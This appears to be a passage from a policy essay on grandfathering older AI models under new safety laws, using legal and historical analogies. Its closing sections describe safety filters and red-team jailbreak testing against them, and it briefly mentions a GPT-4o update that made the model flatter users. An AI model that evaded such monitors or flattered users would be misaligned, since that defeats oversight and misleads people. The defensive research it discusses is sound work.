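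If the harm turns out to be $900,000, and a $22,000 device would lower the risk to 4 percent, the comparison reverses, because keeping the old device now costs $63,000 and replacing it costs $58,000. If removing the old device and installing the new one adds $8,000, replacement comes to $66,000 and the exemption is right. But if the company is renovating anyway and this work adds only $1,000, replacement comes to $59,000, and the company should replace the device.

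This reasoning applies only to precautions that last. Shavell finds no case for an exemption for precautions that a company pays for again in each period, such as regular tank inspections for leaks, because changing them wastes no earlier investment.

Many AI safeguards are of the second kind. Monitoring for misuse and filtering a hosted model each cost about the same per month whether the model is old or new. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is more like installing a scrubber, because the developer pays once and the effect lasts. Shavell's reasoning would therefore support exempting an old model from retraining, or from documentation that the developer can no longer produce, while holding it to the same monitoring standard as a new one. The European Commission's guidelines already excuse retraining in some cases, but the AI Act also delays every other duty for older general-purpose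 models until August 2027.

The scrubber example also assumes that the factory obeyed an earlier rule. Developers of many legacy models had no specific safety rule. Shavell says that without an earlier rule, the old product may have no precaution at all, so society would gain the full benefit of adding one. Only the extra cost of adding it late can then justify an exemption. Some developers took precautions voluntarily, and those should count as much as legally required ones. But a developer that took none has a weaker claim to an exemption than the factory with the old scrubber.

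As in the renovation example, a developer that is already retraining a model can add safety training more cheaply than one that would have to start a training run just for that. This suggests that large updates are a good time to end an exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, an updated general-purpose model keeps the original model's deadline.

Shavell also explains why some exemptions should last forever and others shouldn't. If a new zoning rule requires houses to stand 50 feet from the road, it makes little sense to move an existing house that stands 30 feet away, because moving it will always be expensive and the benefit is mostly a nicer view. Old power plants are different because they become more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve. He concludes that Congress should have put a time limit on their exemption or required owners to show that it was still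 justified. The safeguards available for AI models also improve, so a permanent exemption for a model is hard to defend on these grounds.

### Reliance on the old rules

Developers can also say that it's unfair to change the rules after they've built their models. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, thinks this argument is circular. Companies will expect exemptions only if governments usually give them, so those expectations can't settle what governments should do.

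Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, had already argued that a change in the law is much like any other business risk, and that markets usually handle such risks better than government relief does. In his later article, Kaplow compares legal change to flooding. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on land that floods. Similarly, if companies expect an exemption whenever a product turns out to be dangerous, they will invest too much in products that might be dangerous. Without the exemption, the chance of a future rule gives them a reason to look for hazards early. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, similarly argue that power plant exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness doesn't justify them.

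Training-data records show how this could work in AI. A developer that collected web pages in 2023 could have guessed that regulators would one day ask where its data came from, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act two years earlier. Keeping good records would have been fairly cheap at the time. The Commission's leniency about gaps in old records is reasonable where the records no longer exist, but it gives careless developers more relief than careful ones. If developers expect the same leniency next time, fewer will keep good records.

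Shavell replies that this criticism doesn't apply where the law already sets a safety standard. The factory owner had no choice about which scrubber to install, so a future exemption couldn't have made him choose a worse one. A good regulator would also have considered future changes when setting the original standard. This is a fair answer for factories, but it doesn't work as well for AI models built before there was any standard. Their developers were free to choose how carefully to test them and what records to keep, so the prospect of an exemption could influence those choices.

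Kaplow's argument is also limited, because it assumes that the new rule is good and that companies know in advance how the government treats existing products. He accepts that relief from a bad rule can be useful. AI developers could foresee some kind of rule on dangerous capabilities, but not the details of technical standards that nobody had written yet. The argument is therefore stronger for duties that a careful developer would have thought of anyway than for a requirement to use a particular format or test method.

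He also assumes that companies can insure themselves or spread the risk among many shareholders. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, finds that insurance against changes in the law is largely unavailable, because one new law causes losses for many policyholders at once. Shavell concludes that a softer rule is often better when companies can't insure. This matters little for a large AI developer with thousands of shareholders, but it could matter a lot for a ten-person company whose only product runs on an old model. A legislature could give such small companies more time or money without exempting the large developers.

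An exemption can leave existing companies better off than they were before the rule. Kaplow notes that established companies face less competition if only newcomers have to pay for safeguards. An AI company that releases its first model after the cut-off date has to comply at once, while its larger rivals can keep selling exempt models. The established companies' reliance on the earlier rules could at most justify protecting them from a loss.

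### Users who depend on an old model

Users may have a better claim than developers, because they had no part in deciding how safe the model should be. They can also become strongly attached to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which it had released in 2024, from ChatGPT with almost no warning, and many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others described losing a companion. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

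In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 percent of users chose the model each day. With several hundred million people on ChatGPT, that could still mean several hundred thousand users. The figure probably understates demand, since people without a subscription couldn't choose the model. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead.

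No law forced either withdrawal, so the episode is evidence about users, not regulation. It suggests that suddenly removing a popular model can hurt people in ways that don't show up in a developer's accounts. In the running example, B is worth $2 million a month more to society than A. If A's users would lose more than that by switching, beyond what they pay, society would be better off keeping A. But much of the loss may be temporary, because people can move their work to another model if they have time.

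Ending an exemption also doesn't require withdrawing the model. Users could have kept GPT-4o with an extra filter. But safeguards can upset users too. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a stricter model, and users complained that they were no longer talking to the model they had chosen.

What users want isn't always good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because the update had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Such a model can give people worse advice while making them more attached to it. User protests are therefore a good reason to give advance notice and make changes gradually, but not to leave a model without safeguards.

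### Getting the law passed

A legislature may also need the exemption to pass the law at all, because existing companies can lobby against the law and future ones can't. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, said that regulators can win over existing polluters, or at least weaken their resistance, by exempting them (Harvey, 2016).

Established companies may prefer a strict rule for newcomers to no rule because, as Stavins explains, it raises the cost of entering the market and so protects their profits. Legislators like such a rule because the costs fall on plants that nobody has built yet, and environmental groups often support it because strict standards for new plants look like progress. Owners of ordinary products can also organise, as car owners in California did in the 1960s when they successfully fought a requirement to fit emissions controls to cars already on the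 road. GPT-4o's users showed that AI models can have similar supporters.

An exemption may be worth accepting if the law can't pass without it, but this isn't always so. In the running example, society got $7 million a month with no law and $6 million with a law that exempted A. The political argument also supports only as much exemption as it takes to pass the law. If a company would accept a rule in return for a three-year exemption, it doesn't need a permanent one. However, the company can lobby to extend the exemption when the three years are up.

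### Legal limits on new duties for old products

Constitutional and general legal principles limit what a legislature can impose on older models, but they still allow many safety duties. In the United States, courts presume that a statute doesn't apply to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. The Supreme Court explained in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), in a passage that Shavell quotes, that "settled expectations should not be lightly disrupted". But the Court also said that a law isn't retroactive merely because it upsets expectations. A law that requires a developer to monitor an old model from next January applies to future conduct, while one that fines the developer for not monitoring it last January would be retroactive.

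The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it is severe enough. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the government usually has to pay if a rule removes all economic value from land. The Court also said that owners of goods for sale should expect that new rules might make their property worthless. A developer would therefore struggle to show that a required filter is a taking, particularly if the model stays on sale.

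A duty to disclose trade secrets carries more legal risk. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for revealing a pesticide maker's trade secrets if it had promised by law to keep them confidential. An AI law that made developers publish secret details of old models could face a similar claim, especially if a regulator had promised confidentiality when it collected them.

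American building law is a closer comparison for ordinary safeguards. Shavell notes that zoning rules usually exempt existing buildings but that health and safety rules often don't. For example, courts have made owners with working septic tanks pay to connect to a new sewer. Courts ask whether the public needs the rule to cover existing buildings and whether the burden on owners is unreasonable compared with the benefit. A requirement to add a cheap filter against serious misuse would probably pass that test, while a duty to retrain an old model for a small gain might not.

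EU law protects legitimate expectations mainly where the authorities have given someone precise and unconditional assurances. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that businesses can't count on existing rules staying the same when the EU institutions have discretion to change them. New rules can normally apply immediately to the future effects of a situation that began under the old ones.

In *Mulder* (1988), the Court ruled for dairy farmers because the EU's own scheme had encouraged them to stop selling milk. The EU had paid them to stop for five years. It then introduced production quotas based on a year in which some of them had sold none, which left those farmers without a quota when they wanted to return.

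If the EU ended its open-ended exemption, a company with an exempt high-risk AI system might similarly argue that it had kept its design unchanged because Article 111 rewarded it for doing so. This argument looks weaker than the farmers', since the company gave up nothing at the EU's request and could sell its product throughout. It would be stronger if the EU ended the exemption overnight, because EU law also requires new burdens to be proportionate. A few years' notice would remove most of that objection.

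## Fixed compliance deadlines

Under a fixed compliance deadline, the owner of an older product must bring it up to the new standard or withdraw it by a time the law sets in advance. Lawmakers have used four forms. The simplest sets the same date for all older products. The EU AI Act, for example, gives older general-purpose models until August 2027. A staged deadline requires each company to bring a growing percentage of its products into compliance until all of them comply. A deadline can also depend on a product's age or size, so that the oldest or most dangerous products must comply first. Finally, the law can limit an older product's remaining use, for example to a set number of hours, and let the owner decide when to use them.

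American jets, oil tankers and European power plants lost their exemptions roughly on schedule or earlier, but the EU has repeatedly postponed its deadline for older medical devices.

### Aircraft noise

American noise rules for jets at first applied only to new aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set limits for new designs in 1969 and for all newly built aircraft in 1973. In 1977 it introduced stricter limits, called Stage 3, again only for new aircraft. Airlines could keep flying planes that met only the earlier limits, known as Stage 2 planes. Many airports responded with their own restrictions, which made it hard for airlines to plan their fleets.

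Under the Airport Noise and Capacity Act of 1990, airlines had until 31 December 1999 to convert or retire every Stage 2 jet over 75,000 pounds. *Aviation and the Environment* (2001), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 2,372 such jets in the American fleet when the act became law. In exchange for the deadline, the act made it much harder for airports to add restrictions.

According to GAO's *Aviation Noise*, airlines and manufacturers thought they could phase out the noisier planes by 2000 if they had ten years' notice. Congress gave them nine, with interim targets. The U.S. Code's *49 USC 47528* required the government to base these targets on a detailed economic analysis, which included whether airlines could still grow. Each airline chose one of two schedules.

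| Schedule | End of 1994 | End of 1996 | End of 1998 | End of 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the number of Stage 2 planes by | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Or raise the share of Stage 3 planes in the fleet to | 55% | 65% | 75% | 100% |

The two schedules could have very different effects before the final date. Under the upper schedule, an airline with 50 noisy planes and 50 quiet ones would have had to convert or retire 13 noisy planes by the end of 1994. Under the lower one, it could have kept all 50 noisy planes and bought 12 quiet ones to raise the quiet share to 55 percent. A percentage target for AI would have the same weakness. If a law required 55 percent of a developer's users to be on compliant models, the developer could meet the target by signing up new users without moving anyone off the old model.

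Every airline had to report each year which planes it had added, converted or retired. An airline could ask for a waiver until the end of 2003, but only if 85 percent of its fleet already complied by July 1999, it had made a good-faith effort, it had a plan for the rest, and the waiver was in the public interest. The FAA received ten petitions and granted none. Only one was for permission to keep operating noisy planes after the deadline. The other nine were for permission to fly empty planes to places where they could be stored, exported or converted. Congress changed the law in November 1999 to allow such flights, and added a few more narrow exceptions the following April, according to the FAA's *Changes in Permissible Stage 2 Airplane Operations* (2000).

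Shortly before the deadline, 86 percent of the 7,438 planes covered by the rule complied, according to FreightWaves' *FAA: Older U.S. Planes Are 86-Percent Noise Compliant*. By the end of 1999, all 221 active operators had only compliant planes. The FAA estimates that the number of people living with noise it considers incompatible with housing fell from 2.7 million in 1990 to about 440,000 in 2000. The drop in noise would have been larger if airlines had replaced more planes instead of converting them.

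Before the act passed, estimates of its cost ranged from $17 million to $175 billion. In 1991, GAO forecast a cost of $2.1 billion to $4.6 billion. It later put the actual cost at $3.8 billion to $4.9 billion, which is within the forecast after adjusting for inflation. An airline association estimated $32 billion because it counted the full price of new planes, including those that owners had bought partly to save fuel. AI developers could overstate their costs in the same way, by counting the full cost of training a new model as the cost of replacing an old one.

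The deadline held partly because airlines could afford to comply and had won a concession in return. The interim targets probably helped too. By the last year, most planes complied, so Congress could enforce the deadline without grounding the industry. The FAA had set an earlier deadline of January 1985 for even noisier jets, but Congress weakened it in 1979 by ordering exemptions until 1988 for two-engine jets with fewer than 100 seats.

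### Oil tankers

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a hole in the outer hull wouldn't necessarily release oil. Older single-hull tankers had to leave US waters on a schedule based on their age and size, starting in 1995, with a deadline of 2010 for those over 5,000 gross tons. *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), a National Research Council assessment for the US government, sets out the age limits, which fell from 28 years in 1995 to 23 in 2000 for the largest ships. A large single-hull tanker built in 1974 had to leave in 1999, and one built in 1985 had to leave in 2008. Ships with a double bottom or double sides got five more years.

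Each owner could work out a ship's deadline on the day the law passed. The government didn't need to know how many ships there were, and GAO's *Maritime Industry* (2000) reports that the Coast Guard's records didn't show the number. A percentage target would have been much harder to enforce with such records.

The National Research Council estimated that a full change to double hulls would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings. Building and running such a fleet worldwide would cost about $30 billion extra over 20 years, it estimated, or roughly 10 cents per barrel. But most of this cost came from the requirement for new ships. The Council thought the deadlines were unlikely to remove ships in international trade before the end of their economic life. Between 1990 and 1994, owners had already scrapped more than 90 percent of the very large tankers that reached their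 25-year survey. Tankers without double hulls could also use offshore ports and transfer zones until 2015, an exception that mostly helped the biggest ships. Some smaller tankers did face early retirement from American trade.

The final American deadline for single-hull tankers was 1 January 2015. Helton (2014) notes in *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* that the last of these ships were by then at the end of their working lives. The deadline stayed in place for 25 years partly because it required so little of most owners.

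The same would be true of a long deadline for AI. If developers usually retire hosted models after three years, a five-year deadline would be easy to meet but would have almost no effect on most of those models. It would still matter for specialised tools with long service lives, and it would stop a developer from keeping an occasional profitable old model exempt forever.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, twice moved its deadlines to an earlier date. It had adopted its own double-hull rules in 1992. IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* explains that the rules were gradual because shipyards couldn't convert all the tankers at once without disrupting world trade. Then two old single-hull tankers sank, the *Erika* off France in December 1999 and the *Prestige* off Spain in November 2002.

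| International rules | Oldest designs, without protective ballast tanks | Later designs and smaller tankers |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 1992 | Out at age 30, with restrictions from age 25 | Out at age 30 (smaller tankers exempt) |
| After the *Erika*, agreed in April 2001 | Last ships out in 2007 | Last ships out in 2015 |
| After the *Prestige*, agreed in December 2003 | Last ships out in 2005 | Last ships out in 2010, but some could continue until 2015 |

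The dates in the middle row also appear in a European Union regulation (2002). After the *Prestige* sank, the EU acted before the rest of the world. From October 2003, it closed its ports to single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil and to tankers more than 23 years old, according to the European Parliament's *Double hull or equivalent design requirements for oil tankers*. The IMO agreed on the same final dates two months later.

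Agreement required an extension. A country could let ships under its flag operate until 2015 or until they were 25 years old, whichever came first, if they passed a structural inspection. IN Bose, India's representative at the IMO, explained in *Shipping firms devise strategies to phase out single-hull vessels* that many developing countries weren't expected to have the money to replace their ships by 2010. But other countries could refuse entry to the extended ships. INTERTANKO, an association of tanker owners, lists the EU, China, Australia and South Korea among those that refused, and Japan, India and Singapore among those that allowed them in.

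A ship that can't enter many major ports is worth less to its owner, so these refusals limited the value of the extension. By July 2010, single-hull ships had fallen to almost 7 percent of the fleet, according to PortNews' *Single-hull tankers fall to 7% of the total fleet* (2010). Weak demand after the financial crisis probably also contributed to the decline.

### Power plants with a limited number of hours

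The EU's Large Combustion Plants Directive of 2001 required owners of older power plants either to meet new limits on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and dust from January 2008, or to opt out and run each plant for at most 20,000 more hours between 1 January 2008 and 31 December 2015. Owners had to choose in writing by June 2004, and those who opted out had to report every year how many hours they had left.

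A plant running day and night would use up 20,000 hours in about two years and three months. Spread over the full eight years, the allowance came to 2,500 hours a year, or 29 percent of the time. The owner could save the hours for cold winters, when electricity was expensive and the plant was most needed. For an owner who expected to close a plant soon anyway, running it for limited hours was much cheaper than installing scrubbers, which can cost hundreds of millions of pounds at a large station.

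In Britain, owners opted out about 12 gigawatts of coal and oil plants. Coal was cheap compared with gas in 2011 and 2012, so several owners quickly used up the operating hours the cap allowed. Kingsnorth in Kent closed in December 2012, and Didcot A and Cockenzie followed in March 2013, almost three years before the final date. The cap therefore ended these plants' exemptions early. But because the same prices led many owners to use their hours at the same time, Britain lost a lot of capacity within a few months, which added to worries about winter supply.

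The EU's later Industrial Emissions Directive offered a similar allowance of 17,500 hours from 2016 to 2023, but plants that had already used the first allowance couldn't use this one to get around the cap. To keep running after 2015, they had to meet the stricter limits for new plants.

The cap counted hours rather than emissions, so an hour at half power used up as much of the allowance as an hour at full power. This gave owners a reason to run at full power whenever they ran at all. An AI law could avoid this problem by counting requests or the amount of text a model processes, which developers of hosted models already measure for billing.

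Suppose the law gives Model A, the older model from the earlier example, an allowance equal to 12 months of its current use, to be used within 24 months. The developer could serve everyone on A for a year and then stop, or move half of the use to Model B immediately and serve the other half on A for two years. In both cases, A causes half as much harm as it would under a plain 24-month deadline. The allowance lets the developer keep A for customers who need the most time to switch. It is less useful if a few requests cause most of the harm, because those requests may be among the ones that remain.

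### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 raised the standard of evidence for products such as pacemakers and hip implants. All but the lowest-risk devices generally need a certificate from a notified body, an independent assessor that national authorities appoint. Manufacturers with certificates under the old rules could keep selling their devices until May 2024 at the latest, if they didn't significantly change the design or purpose.

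EU institutions have extended these terms three times. In December 2019, they gave some low-risk devices that newly needed a certificate until May 2024 instead of May 2020. In April 2020, they delayed the start of the regulation by a year because of the pandemic. In March 2023, they moved the final date for older devices from May 2024 to December 2027 for most of the riskiest products and to December 2028 for most others. This lengthened the transition from seven years to more than ten for the first group and more than eleven for the second.

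The main problem was the supply of certificates. Assessors had to get approval under the new regulation before they could certify anything, which took years. By October 2022, they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's proposal for the 2023 extension. About 23,000 certificates were still valid under the old rules. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since one certificate can cover several devices and manufacturers were dropping some products, but assessors clearly couldn't finish in the remaining 19 months. Many manufacturers had also applied late or sent incomplete files.

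By then, enforcing the deadline would have meant taking useful devices away from hospitals, possibly including some with no substitute. The extension was probably the right choice in 2023, even though earlier decisions had made it necessary. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign a contract with an assessor by September 2024, and the device couldn't pose an unacceptable risk.

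The extension also benefited companies that had waited. A manufacturer that paid for new clinical studies in 2019 had to compete for several more years with rivals that hadn't. Because a significant design change ended the exemption, the extension also prolonged the incentive to keep old designs unchanged.

### How long a deadline should be

A deadline must allow enough time for the slowest necessary step. For tankers this was shipyard work, and for medical devices it was assessment. Suppose 400 older AI products need an independent assessment and assessors can finish ten a month in total. (These figures, like the others for AI in this section, are invented.) The work would take 40 months, so a 24-month deadline would leave 160 products still waiting, however hard their developers had tried. Lawmakers would have to train more assessors, let low-risk products skip the assessment, or choose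 a later date.

If capacity isn't the limit, the deadline's length depends on the cost of waiting. In the example from the previous section, each month the company keeps Model A instead of Model B costs society $2 million, and the company will probably keep A until the deadline. A 24-month deadline then costs $48 million. Cutting it to 12 months saves $24 million, and ending the exemption immediately saves all $48 million.

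But these figures leave out the cost of moving customers. Some have built software around A and need to test whether B works as well. With little notice, they have to hire extra staff or go without the service for a while. With more notice, they can switch when they update their software anyway. The table adds an invented cost for moving customers, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

| Months until the deadline | Cost of keeping A | Cost of moving customers | Total |
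|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| 12 | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| 18 | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| 24 | 48 | 6 | 54 |

The best deadline in the table is 12 months. Extending it from 6 to 12 months saves customers $16 million and costs society $12 million, but another six months would save only $6 million for the same cost. If A caused $2 million more harm a month, each month of delay would cost $4 million and the best deadline would be six months. The best deadline is therefore shorter for more harmful models and longer for models that customers can't easily replace.

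This calculation assumes that customers start to move when the law passes. If they wait until the last three months, a 24-month deadline helps them little more than a three-month one but costs society eight times as much.

### Time to recover an investment

When a new zoning plan no longer allows an existing business, many American cities give the owner time to recover their investment before the business must leave, a practice known as amortisation. A California appeals court upheld this approach in *City of Los Angeles v. Gage* (1954). Gage had run a plumbing supply business since 1930 on land that the city later reserved for housing. A 1946 ordinance gave such businesses five years to leave, but Gage stayed past the deadline.

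The court held that banning a future use of land and ending an existing one after a reasonable time differ only in degree. The outcome depends on how the public's gain compares with the owner's loss. Gage's business took in at least $125,000 a year, so the cost of moving, about $5,000, was less than 1 percent of his revenue over the five years. He could also continue the business elsewhere.

This reasoning often supports a short deadline for AI models. Suppose Model A cost $150 million to train and the company recovers $10 million of that each month. It would recover the full cost in 15 months. If Model A had already been on sale for 18 months when the law passed, the company would have no unrecovered training cost to protect. By contrast, recovering the cost of a building can take decades.

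The company doesn't need an exemption that lasts until it has recovered its costs. With the required safeguards, A would still earn $7 million a month. If $70 million were outstanding, the company would recover it in ten months with the safeguards and seven without. Amortisation fits best where a new rule destroys the investment, but most AI safety duties would only make the investment less profitable.

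The argument is stronger for a small company that has spent years on clinical studies for a diagnostic tool and sells it to a few dozen hospitals. If it can't add the safeguards without repeating the studies, it could lose most of its investment under a short deadline. But the deadline should depend on the type of product, as it usually does in zoning, and not on each company's accounts. If exemptions lasted until each model earned back its cost, the worst investments would be exempt longest, and models that never earned it back would be exempt permanently.

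Pennsylvania's supreme court rejected amortisation in 1991, in a case about a bookshop that had 90 days to close. It held that a city can't take away a lawful existing use just by delaying the loss. That decision concerned rights in land, so it doesn't directly apply to a duty to add safeguards to software. The larger problem is that amortisation is based only on the owner's investment. It leaves out the harm the product causes during the wait and the time its users need to adjust, which may matter more for AI models.

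### Why deadlines slip

Missing standards are the most acceptable reason for delay, because a company that guesses what they will require may have to redo the work. The EU gave late standards as a main reason when it postponed its high-risk AI rules in 2026. But standards are rarely missing for every duty. A developer can monitor an old model for misuse before a committee agrees on the format of the technical file. If a law sets one deadline for every duty, the duty that takes longest to prepare for can delay the rest.

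A shortage of assessors is harder to fix late because training and approving them takes years. The shortage can also get worse if manufacturers expect an extension, because they put off applying and assessors then have little reason to hire. When everyone applies near the deadline, the queue is so long that lawmakers have to extend it, as the manufacturers expected.

Companies can also save money by waiting to comply. Suppose two companies each have an old model that needs safeguards costing $3 million a month, and only one adds them by the deadline. If lawmakers then extend the deadline by three years, the company that complied may spend $108 million that its rival saves. After one such extension, few companies will want to comply early the next time.

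A threat to withdraw a product is less credible when users depend on it. No health minister wants a hospital to run out of a device that worked last week. Lawmakers could face similar pressure if a hospital or bank has built its work around an old AI model, or if millions of people are attached to a chatbot. The developer may even benefit from telling these users late, since frightened customers lobby effectively. The aircraft deadline created much less of this pressure because passengers could fly on planes that already complied.

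Public pressure can also shorten deadlines, as it did for tankers after the *Erika* and *Prestige* spills, which were visible and easy to trace to particular ships. Harm from an old AI model, such as fraud with slightly better fake messages, is usually spread over many victims who may never learn which model the criminals used. Without a visible disaster, the people who ask lawmakers for more time will often be better organised than those who would benefit from a shorter deadline.

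### How to make a deadline hold

Staged milestones reveal problems while there is still time to solve them. A law with a 24-month deadline could require a developer to publish a compliance plan by month three, start monitoring misuse by month six, book any required assessment by month nine and give customers a tested replacement by month 15. If half of the developers can't book an assessment by month nine, the regulator has 15 months to find more assessors. The milestones also make customers start switching earlier.

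A developer that misses a milestone should face a consequence before the final deadline, such as a ban on selling the old model to new customers. This pressures the developer without cutting off customers who already depend on the model. For companies with many older products, a percentage target could work as it did for aircraft, but it should count the products or users still on the old standard, so that a company can't meet it just by adding new ones.

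A fee that rises with delay makes waiting less profitable. In the running example, the company earns $10 million a month from A and $9 million from B, so any monthly fee above $1 million makes it switch. The law could set the fee at $0.5 million a month in the first year and $1.5 million after that. The company would then keep A for about a year, which is roughly the best length in the table above. A customer with an unusually good reason to stay on A could offer to cover the fee.

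The US Clean Air Act uses a similar idea for heavy-duty engines. In some cases, a manufacturer that can't meet a new standard may keep selling engines if it pays a penalty for each one. The act requires the penalty to increase over time and to remove any advantage over manufacturers that comply. This requirement addresses the complaint of the manufacturer that did its clinical studies early.

A rich developer may simply pay the fee, however, and the payment doesn't undo a serious attack that its model made possible. Lawmakers would also have to estimate the right amount, and a company shouldn't pay for a delay that the regulator caused. A fee therefore works better for moderate harms in the months before a firm end date than as a replacement for that date.

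Some companies will still have a good reason to be late. The aircraft law required airlines to prove they were nearly finished before they could ask for more time. The possible benefit was also small, since a waiver could cover at most 15 percent of an airline's fleet. All such waivers together would have saved the industry up to $100 million out of about $2 billion, according to the 1991 edition of GAO's *Aviation Noise*.

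The EU's 2023 terms for extending its medical device deadlines were looser. A manufacturer needed only a certificate application, a contract and a device that was still safe. Even so, these terms were better than an unconditional extension because they made manufacturers start the certification process. The EU's 2026 postponement for high-risk AI gave companies extra time whether or not they had prepared.

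To get an extension for an older AI model, a developer could have to show that it has built and tested the safeguards, that it applied for any required assessment by the milestone date, and that the only remaining cause of delay is the assessor's queue or a named group of customers. The extension should then cover only the time spent in that queue or the use of the model by those customers. For example, a hospital that needs six more months on Model A could keep using it while all other customers move to Model B.

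## Duties to add safeguards to older models

A developer can make a model that is already on sale comply with some safety rules within weeks, but can meet others only by building a new model. A legislature that imposes a retrofit duty needs to know which rules are which. Otherwise it may require changes that are impossible, or excuse developers from work they could easily do.

The table sorts common obligations for a hosted model, roughly from the easiest to the hardest to meet.

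| Obligation | What the developer does | Cost for an old hosted model | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Describes the training, abilities and test results | Staff time, more if the original team has left | Gaps in records nobody kept |
| Incident reporting | Collects reports of serious harm and sends them to a regulator | Small if the company already does this for newer models | Incidents nobody noticed at the time |
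| Security of weights | Restricts who can copy the weights and watches for theft | Small if newer models share the same servers | A theft that has already happened |
| Input and output filters | Blocks dangerous requests and answers | From under 1 percent to about 24 percent more computing in Anthropic's tests | Answers the model has already given |
| Access limits | Checks who customers are, caps use or closes risky functions | Lost sales and the cost of the checks | What earlier users learned |
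| Further safety training | Trains the model to refuse or respond with more care | A training run, new tests and some unhappy customers | The dangerous knowledge, which stays in the weights |
| Removal of knowledge | Changes the weights so that the model does badly on a dangerous subject | A training run and some loss of useful knowledge | Often the knowledge itself, which can return |
| Changes to training data | Removes material and trains again from scratch | About the cost of a new model | The old model, since the result is a different one |

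The model's age matters very little for the first three rows. A developer can run new tests on a five-year-old model and publish the results, because the weights haven't changed, though it can't recreate lost training records. Reporting and security also overlap, because the European Commission treats the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, which providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have to report.

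Access limits are easy to add too, because the developer controls the accounts. xAI added limits in January 2026 after people used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. It first limited image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Journalists soon found that the separate Grok app still produced such images. A retrofit duty should therefore cover every service through which a company offers the model.

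### What filters cost and how well they work

A filter is usually a second, smaller model that reads requests and answers, and stops exchanges that look dangerous. Anthropic built one to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and led to refusals in an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations, or about one in 260.

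*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version that needs much less computation. While the model writes, a simple calculation called a probe scores the model's internal signals for danger. This adds almost no computation because the model produces those signals anyway. If the score is high, a separate classifier checks the whole exchange, and the filter combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the filter flagged one in 2,000 as dangerous.

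The new filter uses 3.5 percent as much computing as the older one. If the older one took about 24 percent of the model's own computing, the new one takes a little under 1 percent. This is a rough estimate because the company tested the two filters on different models. For Larch 1, the fictional model that costs $10 per thousand requests, the new filter would add less than 10 cents to that cost.

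The newer filter also held up better against attack. Testers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older filter. None of them found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts outside the testing programme did find such a method for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. One weakness is too few to estimate a precise rate, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The filter also covers only these weapons, so a developer would need other filters for fraud or hacking.

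Most of this would work for an older model. In one test, the company protected Claude Opus 4 with a classifier it had trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a later model. The probe is harder to reuse because it reads the signals of one model, so the developer must train a new one for each old model it keeps. Without a probe, the developer could use the intermediate version, which needs about 28 percent of the computing the older filter uses, or roughly 7 percent of what the model itself uses. That would add about 70 cents to Larch 1's $10.

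Computing cost is a weak reason to exempt an old hosted model from filtering. The case for an exemption is stronger for a model with very few users, because setting up and testing a filter takes about the same staff time however many people use the model.

### Further training and unlearning

Further safety training makes the model itself less likely to help with a dangerous request by rewarding it for refusing or responding more carefully. A filter leaves that likelihood unchanged.

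OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5 after releasing it in August 2025. In early October, it replaced the version in ChatGPT with one trained to respond better to users in distress. In a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the old version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 77 percent of them and the new one in 91 percent. OpenAI designed and scored the test, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, the episode shows that a developer can, within two months, retrain a model that hundreds of millions of people already use.

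GPT-5 was an easy case because its team and training software were still in place. For a model from several years earlier, the developer might first have to rebuild that software. A hospital that had tested the old version would also have to test the retrained one. Developers often sell businesses fixed versions of a model, labeled by date, to spare them this retesting. Under a duty to retrain, businesses could no longer rely on those versions staying the same, whereas a good filter affects few people whose requests aren't suspicious.

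Safety training also leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. Unlearning is meant to remove it. In a common method, the developer trains the model to do badly on texts about, say, making a virus more infectious, and trains it on ordinary texts to preserve its other skills. Afterwards, the model fails test questions on the dangerous subject.

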